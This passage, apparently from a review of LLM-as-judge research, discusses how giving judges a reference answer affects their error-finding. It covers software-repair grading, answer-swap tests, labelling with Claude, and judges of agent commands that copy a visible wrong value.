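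In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), which tests models on repairing software, the reference was a recorded fix and did no such harm. On one type of task, judges without it had a false-positive rate of 14.3%, 1.6 times the rate of judges with it. Both groups almost never rejected valid code. In one case, the judge with the reference recognised a different fix as equivalent, while the judge without it marked the fix down for a problem in a test file that didn't affect how the fix worked. Critics of explanations who have a reference solution also need to recognise equivalents, because an explanation can reach an answer by an unexpected route.

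### Showing a critic the answer key

Critics have no answer key for new problems, so it isn't enough to score judges only when they have the key. Yeadon and colleagues recommend also testing judges without the answer, reporting results separately for solutions with right and wrong answers, and measuring how well judges locate errors. They also suggest swapping the answer as an easy test. If the verdict changes when only the answer does, the score partly measures how much the judge relies on the answer.

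Such a test would also help with automatic labelling. Theron gave Claude Opus 5.5 the answer and a reference derivation, and Claude found an error in all but 32 of the solutions with wrong answers. An accurate labeller would find errors in nearly all of these solutions, but the second swap shows that judges also find errors in sound solutions when the key is wrong. One author labelled 30 disputed solutions without seeing Claude's labels and chose the same step as Claude in 28, which is better evidence that the labels are accurate.

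Who writes the reference also matters. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied judges that check single values in an AI agent's commands, such as the ID of a car it wants to rent. When the team hid the source of the right value and left a wrong value in view, judges usually preferred the wrong one. The judges did far better when a separate model read the full history and wrote the expected value without seeing the agent's choice. The separate model can still be wrong, but it can't copy the agent's mistake.

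When evaluating explanations, the simplest precaution is to ask the judge for a critique before showing it the answer. In the physics study, judges that critiqued first and revised their verdicts after seeing the answer had the highest localization score of any condition, 0.418. They flagged more sound solutions than judges that saw the certified answer from the start, so their balanced accuracy was slightly lower. Some also dropped correct objections once they saw that the answer was right, so an evaluator should keep both the first and revised critiques.
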